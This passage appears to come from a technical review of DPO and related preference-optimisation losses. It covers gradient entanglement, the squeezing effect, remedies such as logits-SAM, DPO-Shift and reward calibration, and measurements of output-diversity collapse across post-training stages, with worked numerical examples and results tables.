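Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement, because the change in each response's log-probability depends on the other's gradient. The chosen response loses probability when the inner product of the two gradients, g_w·g_l, exceeds ‖g_w‖², and the rejected response gains probability when it exceeds ‖g_l‖². The difference between the two changes is C‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the margin grows even when both probabilities rise or both fall.

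Suppose g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The inner product is 1.6, so the chosen response's log-probability changes by −0.6C and the rejected one's by −2.4C. Both fall, but the margin grows by 1.8C. If the cosine is 0.3 instead, the inner product is 0.6 and the chosen response's log-probability rises by 0.4C.

In general, the chosen response's probability falls when the cosine between the two responses' gradients is greater than ‖g_w‖/‖g_l‖. If the rejected response's gradient is twice as long, any cosine above 0.5 is enough. If the chosen response's gradient is longer, its probability cannot fall, though the rejected response's may rise. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer, which would explain why both probabilities often fall together.

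Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive the same condition. The chosen response's log-probability never rises less or falls more than the rejected one's, but they also claim this of probabilities, where it can fail. In the example with a cosine of 0.8, if C is 0.1 and the chosen and rejected responses start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, the chosen response's probability falls by about 0.03 and the rejected one's by only 0.002.

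### Shared tokens and overlapping gradients

Responses that differ in a single token rarely cause trouble if that token comes last. Yuan and colleagues analyse one-token responses from a model that spreads its probability evenly over M tokens and has only its last layer trainable. The inner product of the chosen and rejected log-probability gradients is then −1/M times the squared length of the hidden embedding. Because this is negative, the chosen token gains probability and the rejected one loses it.

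DPO can lower the probability of tokens in the chosen response if the rejected response shares them after the two diverge. Suppose the chosen response is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment", and the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative". DPO pushes the token's logit up in the chosen response in proportion to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and down in the rejected one in proportion to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the two positions share their logits completely, the net push is downward, and "sentiment" becomes less likely in both responses. A longer shared ending adds more such losses. The effect reverses if the model gives the shared tokens a lower probability after the chosen response's opening than after the rejected one's.

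To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, using pairs of responses that differed only in the word "Positive" or "Negative". When the response was that single word, DPO raised the chosen response's log-probability. When the word "sentiment" followed, the log-probability fell, and it fell further when the ending was "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "Positive" and "Negative" pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients for some words that appeared in both responses had cosine similarities close to 1.

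The first-order condition itself did worse. With both endings, the measured inner products stayed below the threshold, so the condition predicted that the chosen response would gain probability. Yuan and colleagues attribute the error to the approximation. The condition may also have failed because it describes a step on one pair, whereas each real step also followed the gradients of other pairs with the same ending.

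They also trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses tended to rise and fall together, ending higher overall for a Mistral model and lower for a Llama model. Four losses with an extra term for the chosen response all made that response more likely. One of them, DPOP, applies its term only while the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model, and otherwise behaves like DPO.

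### One step of the squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) isolates the half of the loss that lowers the probability of the rejected response. Suppose a model has four options for the next token, A, B, C and D, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training takes one step of gradient descent on the log-probability of D. The derivative of log p(D) is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 with respect to D's logit, and −p with respect to the logit of any other option, where p is that option's probability. A step of size 1 subtracts these derivatives from the logits, which changes them by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99. The second row of the table shows the resulting probabilities.

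| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Push D down | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Push A down | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Push C up and D down | 0.610 | 0.174 | 0.213 | 0.003 |

Only A's probability increases, rising by 0.103. D's probability was only 0.01 before the update, so more than nine tenths of A's gain comes from B and C, neither of which was the rejected response.

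When a small training step pushes one option down, another option gains probability if its own probability is greater than the sum of all the squared probabilities minus the rejected option's probability. When D is rejected, this threshold is 0.538 − 0.01, or about 0.53, and only A exceeds it. When A is rejected, the threshold is negative, so all the others gain, as in the third row. If all options start out equally likely, the threshold is zero and the lost probability spreads evenly. Ren and Sutherland prove that the most likely of the remaining options always gains. The others only tend to lose, and this tendency is stronger when the distribution is more peaked and the rejected option is less likely.

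The last row shows a complete preference comparison between C and D at one position. The terms that raised A, B and C in the second row now cancel, so C's logit rises by 1, D's falls by 1 and the other two stay the same. C's probability more than doubles, and A's falls slightly. Squeezing therefore cannot explain a fall in probability at the first token where two responses differ. It can act at later tokens, where the preceding text differs and the two pushes no longer cancel. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation and leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work.

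### Squeezing in language models

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in real training by fine-tuning Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text. Under DPO, all of these log-probabilities eventually fell. Paraphrases of the chosen response fell more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected one, so the model was still learning the preference.

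To find where the missing probability had gone, they then summed the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position in the chosen response. In the run they describe, this total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO, so the model had become more certain of its next token. The total does not show whether the same tokens remained most likely throughout, because it uses whichever token is most likely at each checkpoint.

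Off-policy pairs, whose responses come from people or other models, are the worst case for squeezing. Their rejected responses are likely to contain tokens that the policy already considers improbable, like D in the example. Pushing these down achieves little and takes a lot of probability from the other options. A response sampled from the policy consists mostly of likely tokens, so rejecting it is closer to pushing down A. Longer SFT on the chosen responses also made the later falls in probability faster. This fits the theory, because SFT makes the distribution more peaked and leaves the rejected responses further down in it.

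*3D-Properties* compares on-policy and off-policy pairs using two Baichuan2 models trained on mathematics problems. Each on-policy pair consisted of the best and worst of eight samples from the model. The off-policy pairs used the dataset's reference solutions as chosen responses and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5's responses as rejected ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 awarded full marks, averaged over two test sets.

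| Chosen | Rejected | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8 | 46.6 |

For the 13B model, only the two settings with off-policy rejected responses did worse than no DPO, as the squeezing account would predict. The 33B results fit less well, since the fully off-policy setting came second. The responses differed in quality and style as well as source, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of squeezing.

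Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to include the rejected responses in the SFT data, which makes them more likely before DPO begins. At that point, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained only on chosen responses. The table shows how often two judges preferred the new model after both models went through the same DPO stage. The experiment used a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model trained on HH-RLHF.

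| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge (%) | Claude 3 as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 54.3 |

The new model's most likely tokens also gained less probability during DPO, and other responses lost probability more slowly. The method needs no change to the loss, but it doubles the SFT data. It also changes the reference model, so weaker squeezing may not be the only cause of the gain. The two judges' estimates of the gain differ considerably.

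### Disagreement about where the probability goes

Jian and colleagues extend the squeezing claim to complete DPO updates. They present a theorem that if the chosen response loses probability, the rejected one does too, and the lost probability goes mainly to the model's most likely output. The first part holds because the margin grows. The second part is not true in general. For example, it fails when the chosen response is itself the most likely output, as in the earlier experiment where training OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

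It can fail in other cases too. As in the earlier example from that experiment, suppose a single number represents each token, and its logit is that number times the hidden embedding.

| Token | Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0 | 0.600 | 0.360 |
| Unlabelled | 3 | 0.200 | 0.538 |
| Chosen | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.066 |
| Rejected | −1 | 0.100 | 0.036 |

The chosen token's number is higher than the rejected token's, so DPO increases the hidden embedding, by 0.5 in this example. The chosen token becomes 1.8 times as likely as the rejected one, but the probability goes to the token with the highest number, and the token that was previously most likely loses 0.24 in probability. Softmax moves probability toward the most likely option when each logit can change freely, but shared weights can move it elsewhere.

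Jian and colleagues support their theorem with one arithmetic question, 11 × 12. They sampled 500 answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and ran DPO on five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out the most likely answer. The correct answers gained probability and the incorrect ones lost it, but the omitted answer also gained. A model's most likely answer can therefore gain probability without being in the training data, even when training otherwise works as intended, although a single prompt is little evidence of how often this happens.

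*3D-Properties* instead predicts that probability disperses over unseen responses. This is the third of its three "D"s, after a drastic drop in the rejected response's probability and a degradation of DPO into merely suppressing rejected responses. The paper tests them on a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Four chosen and four rejected responses each started at a probability of 0.12, which left 0.02 for each of the two unseen ones. As the previous section described, the unseen responses gained probability even though they started as the least likely, which is the opposite of squeezing. DPO kept pushing down the rejected responses, but nothing in its loss directly pushed down the unseen ones.

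The explanation of the first two properties is less convincing. *3D-Properties* differentiates the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities and finds that the derivative for the rejected response is larger in magnitude by a factor of π(y_w)/π(y_l). If the chosen response has probability 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, the factor is 100, and it grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. But training changes logits and weights, and the derivative of a small probability with respect to its logit is roughly the probability itself, which cancels the growth. The loss's derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal in magnitude and opposite in sign.

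The paper's comparison with reward models has the same problem. It differentiates with respect to the rewards, so it finds that reward models have balanced gradients, but DPO's gradients are just as balanced with respect to its own implied rewards. The comparison therefore doesn't explain why a 33-billion-parameter reward model trained more steadily than a DPO model of the same size on the same data. One possible explanation is that it is difficult to use one network both to rank responses and to write them.

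### Curvature and sharpness-aware training

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse squeezing through the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its gradient changes. They use the same simplified setting as Ren and Sutherland, a classifier with fixed features, and follow its residual. This is the vector of probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the target option and 0 for the others. To first order, each gradient step multiplies the residual by

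I − ημH

Here I is the identity matrix, μ is the squared length of the feature vector, and H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Each diagonal entry of H is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that option, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the product of two options' probabilities. In ordinary training, the parts of the residual along directions of high curvature shrink fastest. Pushing an option down reverses the sign of η, so these parts grow fastest. Luo and colleagues attribute squeezing to this growth.

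Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) can slow this shift of probability towards the most likely option. SAM first moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The loss on a rejected option increases as that option becomes more likely, so SAM computes the gradient at a point where the distribution is less extreme. In the four-option example, pushing D down without SAM gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.803, 0.139, 0.056 and 0.002. Moving the logits a distance of 0.5 before computing the gradient changes these to 0.790, 0.148, 0.059 and 0.002. A still gains probability while B and C lose it, but the changes are slightly smaller.

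Full SAM nearly doubles the computation because it needs a second pass through the network. Luo and colleagues therefore apply the preliminary move only to the output layer. This version, called logits-SAM, added 2 to 3% to the training time of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. In their plots for this model and GPT-2, it raised the log-probability of the chosen responses and stopped the most likely responses from becoming more likely.

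They combined it with DPO and two other losses, SLiC-HF and CPO. The first results column shows the Pythia model's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries of Reddit posts, as judged by GPT-5-mini. The other columns are for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

| Loss | Summaries (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 34.8 | 13.1 | 19.0 |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 36.6 | 13.9 | 23.1 |
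| SLiC-HF | 31.4 | 8.9 | 19.1 |
| SLiC-HF with logits-SAM | 32.8 | 10.6 | 21.1 |
| CPO | 39.4 | 9.0 | 19.2 |
| CPO with logits-SAM | 45.4 | 13.3 | 21.4 |

The improvement is consistent and the method takes little extra compute, but the results depend on ρ. Luo and colleagues tried three values of ρ for logits-SAM while keeping each loss's other settings fixed. With DPO on the summaries, ρ = 0.0001 gave the 36.6% in the table, but ρ = 0.001 gave 29.9%, well below DPO alone. SAM often improves generalisation in other kinds of training, so weaker squeezing may not be the only reason for the gains.

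### Weighting the two responses differently

Most other remedies change the balance between the two halves of the loss. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, point out that any loss that depends on the two log-probabilities moves the weights along the same two gradients:

d_w × g_w − d_l × g_l

This is called the incentive-score decomposition. The incentives d_w and d_l are numbers that depend on the loss, and the scores are the gradients g_w and g_l. DPO and IPO always give the chosen and rejected responses equal incentives. SimPO divides by response length, so a chosen response half as long as the rejected one gets twice the incentive. Adding an SFT term increases only d_w.

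Repeating the first-order calculation with these incentives shows which balance keeps the chosen response from falling and the rejected one from rising. If c is the cosine between the two gradients and is positive, the condition is

c × ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖ ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ (1/c) × ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. For gradients of lengths 1 and 2 with a cosine of 0.8, the band runs from 1.6 to 2.5. DPO's ratio of 1 is below it, so both responses become less likely, while a ratio of 3 would make both more likely. The band narrows to a single point as the cosine approaches 1.

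*DPO-Shift* raises d_w/d_l to 1/f by multiplying the rejected response's log-ratio to the reference by a number f between 0 and 1. In the example, f = 0.6 is just low enough to keep the chosen response's log-probability from falling, but the margin grows by only 0.84C per step, compared with 1.8C under DPO. At f = 0.95, the chosen response's log-probability still falls by 0.52C per step.

The paper proves this trade-off for a single step. Compared with DPO, the chosen response gains an extra amount proportional to (1 − f) × g_w·g_l, and the margin changes by an amount proportional to (1 − f) × (g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²). For an SFT version of Llama 3 8B, g_w·g_l was positive in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, so a smaller f helps the chosen response in most pairs and hurts it in the rest. The difference g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖² was negative in 81.7% of pairs, so the margin usually grows more slowly than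 with DPO.

MT-Bench scores suggest that a small shift is enough.

| f | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

The best fixed value of f improved Llama's score by 0.2 points and Qwen's not at all, and low values lost much of DPO's gain over the SFT models, which scored 5.64 and 5.88. Raising f gradually from 0.95 to 1 during training gave Qwen its best score, 7.04, but gave Llama the same score as DPO. The scores vary irregularly with f, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 may be noise.

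Setting f above 1 is dangerous. Llama trained with f = 1.05 soon produced unreadable text, because lowering both log-ratios by the same amount reduces the loss when f is above 1, so training rewards making both responses unlikely. The same change increases the loss when f is below 1.

Flex-DPO, a remedy from *3D-Properties*, gives the chosen and rejected log-ratios separate coefficients. It amounts to the same change as *DPO-Shift*, with f equal to the rejected coefficient divided by the chosen one. With the chosen coefficient fixed at 0.1, lowering the rejected one below 0.08 no longer gave consistent improvements in a test on writing poems to a strict format. A rejected coefficient of 0.08 corresponds to an f of 0.8, close to where the MT-Bench scores began to decline.

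No fixed f works for every pair, because the band depends on the gradients. Chen and colleagues propose reward calibration, which continually adjusts the ratio of the incentives towards ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖, the centre of the band on a logarithmic scale. At this ratio, the chosen response in the example gains 0.28C and the rejected one loses 0.57C, so the margin grows by 0.85C, less than half as much as under DPO. Yuan and colleagues had suggested dividing each gradient by its own length, which gives the same ratio. They also outlined a loss that would use a learned mask to compare only the tokens that distinguish the two responses.

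To save time, reward calibration estimates the gradient lengths from the output layer or the last adapter and averages them over recent steps. Calibration increased training time from 11 to 11.4 hours for a Mistral 7B model with small adapters, and from 50 to 59 minutes for full fine-tuning of a 410-million-parameter Pythia. With calibration, more runs kept the probability of the chosen response stable while that of the rejected response fell.

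The benchmark gains are harder to interpret. DPO's largest gain was on Mistral 7B, where its average over six benchmarks rose from 24.3 to 36.4 with calibration. But without calibration, DPO scored 22.7% on ARC, a mostly four-option test on which guessing gives about 25%, while solving 37.6% of grade-school mathematics problems, as many as the other models. A model that could only guess on ARC should not solve that many. Its scores on ARC and two other benchmarks were also identical to those of another failed run with a different loss. An evaluation error therefore seems a likelier explanation for the gain than calibration. Models trained with the other five losses averaged between 35.9 and 36.4 without calibration, and their averages changed by at most 0.4 points with it.

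On Qwen2.5 7B, calibration raised DPO's average by 0.5 points, a small gain given standard errors of 0.5 to 3 points on individual benchmarks. The evidence is stronger for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, where the calibrated DPO model won 70.6% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons against the uncalibrated one. When the loss already weighted the two responses separately, the calibrated model won only 51.4%.

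### Effects on the quality of outputs

Raising the chosen response's probability does not reliably improve the model's outputs. CPO and SLiC-HF both add an SFT term, and both raised that probability in Yuan and colleagues' runs. In Luo and colleagues' comparison without logits-SAM, CPO beat DPO on summaries but SLiC-HF did not, and both scored about 4 points lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The SFT term may not be responsible, since the three losses differ in other ways. But Im and colleagues also saw the AlpacaEval 2 score fall sharply when they added an SFT term to DPO itself.

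*DPO-Shift* illustrates the gap between the two goals. At f = 0.95, chosen responses had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the average token in a chosen response was about four times as likely as under DPO. The same setting scored slightly below DPO on MT-Bench with Llama and tied with it on Qwen. It did better in a separate comparison, but the judge in that comparison saw the dataset's chosen response and gave credit for resembling it.

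Part of the explanation is that chosen responses are not always worth imitating. Yuan and colleagues distinguish responses that a developer wants the model to reproduce, such as correct solutions or a stronger model's outputs, from responses that are only the better of two attempts sampled during training. Even correct solutions may not be the best targets. In the *3D-Properties* experiment, pairing reference solutions with each model's own worst answers barely changed the performance of either Baichuan2 model, while pairing each model's best answers with its worst improved both.

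Safety training gives a clearer reason to prevent displacement, because a model that doesn't refuse may give a harmful answer. Luo and colleagues repeated Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT, using SORRY-Bench prompts. They also tested the CHES similarity filter from Razin and colleagues' work, set to keep half the pairs.

| Method | Refusals on training prompts (%) | Refusals on test prompts (%) |
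|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.5 | 72.3 |
| DPO | 77.0 | 70.8 |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | 84.6 | 78.5 |
| Filtered pairs with logits-SAM | 93.2 | 87.7 |

Logits-SAM alone prevented the decline but did little more, whereas combining it with the filter raised refusals on the test prompts by about 15 points. DPO did much less damage here than in the original experiment, so these results do not show whether logits-SAM could prevent a collapse as large as the original one.

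## Effects on output diversity

A model trained with DPO often gives much the same answer each time a user repeats a prompt. This may be partly because DPO's closed-form solution raises the preference odds to the power 1/β, and partly because of the squeezing effect. But when researchers measured diversity in one model family after every training stage, they found that much of the loss came before DPO, and that DPO increased diversity on a few tasks.

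### Measures of diversity

Entropy describes the model's probabilities directly. Most other measures need samples, and they vary in what counts as a difference between two samples. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 responses to each prompt and computed four measures.

| Measure | What it compares | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Distinct sequences of one to five tokens, relative to the number expected from random draws | Higher means more varied wording |
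| Semantic | Average cosine distance between embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning | 0 if all responses have the same meaning |
| Vendi score | Effective number of distinct responses, computed from the same embeddings | From 1 to 16 |
| Logical | Whether sentences in one response imply or contradict those in another | Above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications |

Suppose the 16 responses fall into two groups of eight, with embeddings that are identical within each group and unrelated between groups. The semantic distance is then 0.53 and the Vendi score is 2. If 15 responses are identical and one differs, the distance falls to 0.125 and the Vendi score to 1.26.

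These are per-input measures, because they compare responses to the same prompt. Across-input measures compare responses to different prompts. A model that picks at random from a few stock replies, whatever the question, has some per-input diversity but little across-input diversity. If a model instead tailors its answer to each question but repeats that answer whenever the question is asked, its responses vary across prompts but not for any one prompt.

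Lexical and semantic diversity can move in opposite directions. On a story-writing task, one Olmo 3 model's wording became more varied over post-training (lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80), while its stories became more similar in meaning (semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

### Why the optimum favours majorities

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) applies the closed form to a divided population. If 80% of people prefer one of two responses, the reference probabilities are equal and β = 0.1, the model favors the majority's response by odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. The response preferred by the other 20% makes up about 0.0001% of the samples.

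The analysis extends to more than two responses by assuming that the share of people who like a response best is proportional to exp(r), where r is the response's reward. In an example survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, the minimum wage answer gets 99.996% of the probability.

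However, the size of the amplification also depends on second and third choices, which a survey of favourites does not record. If everyone who chose basic income or lower taxes prefers training to a higher minimum wage, the vote between these two leading answers is only 55 to 45 in favour of the minimum wage. In a direct comparison of the two, the optimum gives the minimum wage 88%.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Like Slocum and colleagues, they attribute it to the KL penalty. They propose a different regulariser, meant to make the model's probabilities match the raters' preferences.

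*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising the average reward, not from the KL penalty, which opposes it. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would put all its probability on the response with the highest reward. The paper proposes dividing each sampled response's reward by the response's probability. If training treats the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient, the policy ends with probabilities proportional to the rewards, so two responses with rewards of 3 and 1 get probabilities of 75% and 25%.

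The two accounts are compatible, because the KL penalty has two parts:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

The first part, H(π), is the policy's entropy, which favours spreading probability out. The second favours responses to which the reference model already assigns high probability. Slocum and colleagues object to having one coefficient, β, control both. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 can restore the minority's share, but it also ties the policy ten times more strongly to the reference model.

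*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same decomposition to argue that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives every response a nonzero probability if the reference model does. This guarantee is weak because a nonzero probability can be very small. The minority's response in the 80% example also keeps a nonzero probability, but a user would need about a million samples to see it.

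Karouzos and colleagues cite a stronger claim by GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), that the target distribution of KL-regularised reinforcement learning has a single mode by construction. Taken literally, this is not always true, since two responses with equal rewards and equal reference probabilities stay equally likely at any β. But two good responses will rarely receive exactly the same learned reward, and at β = 0.01, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

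The argument also holds only if disagreement between raters is worth preserving. Slocum and colleagues used the dialogue dataset HH-RLHF, and they note that its raters disagree about 37% of the time and that much of this disagreement may be random error. If so, amplifying the majority preference removes noise, much as a majority vote does.

They also overstate the risk to choices that hardly matter. If people prefer one of two synonyms 51% of the time, the optimal model would choose it only 60% of the time at β = 0.1, as calculated earlier, not nearly every time as they suggest.

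Most datasets have one label per pair, so their optimum is more extreme than in any of these examples. Ordinary training stops well before reaching it, although repeated rounds with an updated reference model can bring the policy closer to it. The diversity a real model loses therefore has to be measured experimentally.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summarisation, coding, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. Besides the base model, the checkpoints come from three lines of training:

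- The Think line starts with SFT on 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models. DPO and reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards follow.
- The Instruct line has the same three stages, but its SFT data come from more sources and omit the reasoning.
- Six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to RL.

The team sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and removed any reasoning before measuring the answers. The table shows the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

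| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93 |

The SFT stage in the Instruct row started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint and raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. SFT can therefore add diversity as well as remove it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the increase to the broader data, but acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may behave differently from training a fresh one.

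DPO then removed 37% of the remaining diversity in the Instruct line, compared with about 11% in the Think line. These are averages, and the losses varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Line | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (news summaries) | Instruct | 0.282 | 0.083 |
| CRUXEval (predicting program output) | Instruct | 0.218 | 0.068 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Instruct | 0.327 | 0.158 |
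| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | Instruct | 0.105 | 0.141 |
| MATH algebra | Think | 0.054 | 0.061 |
| MATH geometry | Think | 0.107 | 0.114 |
| MBPP (short programs) | Think | 0.081 | 0.084 |

The last four rows are the only cases where DPO increased semantic diversity. The three Think increases are small enough to be noise, but the GSM8K increase is large. Diversity also rose among correct GSM8K answers alone, from 0.098 to 0.137. RL then reduced diversity across all GSM8K answers to 0.078.

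Large losses of diversity sometimes came with large improvements in quality. On XSum, a judge model preferred the Instruct line's summaries to the reference summaries 52% of the time before DPO and 94% after. A model that learns what a good summary looks like will produce summaries that are more alike.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out reasoning narrows the answers. They started each Think response with an empty reasoning block, so that the model answered directly, and report that diversity did not recover on any task. Their summarisation figures contradict this. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, the final Think model's diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became worse, with the win rate falling from 38% to 12.5%, so the added variety may be mostly mistakes.

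### Removed errors and real narrowing

Some loss of diversity is desirable, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both across all responses and across only the correct ones. If diversity falls overall but not among correct responses, training has mainly removed errors, whereas an equal fall among correct responses means the model has lost useful variety.

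The paper attributes 83% of the drop in diversity on IFEval to real narrowing. The share is 57 to 64% on the three mathematics tasks, 38% on the coding test MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval, another coding test. The MBPP figure looks too low, because the drop among correct responses was 65% as large as the drop among all responses. From the base model to the final Think model, diversity fell from 0.196 to 0.064 among correct responses and from 0.291 to 0.089 among all responses.

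The HumanEval figure is also uncertain. The base model solved only 14% of the problems in 16 attempts, so its diversity among correct responses was measured on a small and probably easy subset.

Lost diversity matters when a developer samples several answers and takes the most common one. On GSM8K, this majority vote raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised the final Think model's by only 0.4 points. Much of that difference arose because the Think model was already at 93% and had little room to improve. MATH algebra allows a fairer comparison, because the Think model without reasoning and an RL-Zero model both answered about 49% of questions correctly. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

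### Loss and data in the Olmo 3 comparison

The study shows that DPO can have very different effects in different training runs, but not how much of the narrowing comes from the DPO loss itself. No checkpoint was trained on the same pairs with a different preference loss. The Think and Instruct lines also differed in their SFT data, their diversity before DPO, and their preference pairs, with the Instruct pairs omitting reasoning, for example.

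One could separate the effect of the loss from that of the data by training one SFT checkpoint with two losses on each of two datasets, giving four models. If diversity depended mainly on the loss, models trained with the same loss would have similar diversity even when their datasets differed. Karouzos and colleagues could not run this experiment because they worked with released checkpoints.

Their explanation for the small DPO effect in the Think line is also doubtful. They suggest that both responses in each pair were already close to the model's most likely output, which would make the gradients small. But other models generated the responses, and every DPO pair starts at a margin of zero, where the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has magnitude β/2 regardless of the responses. The Think line started DPO with less diversity, but this does not explain why it also lost a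 smaller proportion of it.

It is unclear whether dropping the KL penalty preserves diversity, as has been suggested based on the RL-Zero models. The RL stages of the Think and Instruct lines had no KL penalty either, yet diversity rose slightly in one and fell slightly in the other. The RL-Zero models also learned much less, answering 50 to 61% of GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 80% for the final Instruct model and 93% for Think.

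### ORPO and DPO in 2024

The 2024 *ORPO* paper compares the diversity of outputs from two losses, although on weak models. Its measure is the average cosine similarity of the embeddings of five responses to each of 160 AlpacaEval prompts, sampled at a temperature of 1. Higher similarity means less diversity. The paper calls this lexical diversity, but embeddings mainly capture meaning.

| Model | Similarity per input | Similarity across inputs |
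|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 0.801 | 0.602 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 0.891 | 0.517 |
| Llama 2 7B, SFT then DPO | 0.889 | 0.566 |
| Llama 2 7B, ORPO | 0.901 | 0.509 |

Training with ORPO produced more similar answers to the same prompt than training with DPO did, but less similar answers across different prompts. The ORPO paper concludes that ORPO concentrates probability on the desired tokens and fits responses more closely to each instruction. The first conclusion is consistent with ORPO's loss, whose SFT term pulls probability towards a single chosen response.

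However, the DPO models were poor baselines. DPO raised Phi-2's AlpacaEval 2 score only from 0.1% to 0.8%, while ORPO reached 6.4%. The Llama 2 model trained with SFT and DPO produced outputs that the team could not evaluate on that benchmark. A model that has barely learned to follow instructions may give varied answers to one prompt and similar answers to different ones because it often ignores the prompt. The results are therefore weak evidence of how ORPO compares with well-tuned DPO.

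### Story generation and the use of entropy

Stories are a good test of diversity because a story prompt has no single correct answer. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani et al., 2026) compared stories from public base models and their instruction-tuned versions, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for Qwen2.5 and 1 to 70 billion for Llama 3. The researchers had another model label each story by eight attributes, such as the main character's name, the location and the genre, and measured diversity as the entropy of these labels.

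The variety of stories increased with model size for base models but decreased for instruction-tuned models. A tuned model still wrote less varied stories than the base model when asked to brainstorm first or to write several different stories in one response.

Springer and colleagues attribute the low diversity to narrow SFT data. In their own SFT runs, models that fitted the data better were less diverse, and adding more examples reduced diversity further. This would explain why larger models are less diverse, since they fit the data more closely. Preference training could also have reduced diversity in the public models, since Llama 3 Instruct, for example, went through DPO as well as SFT.

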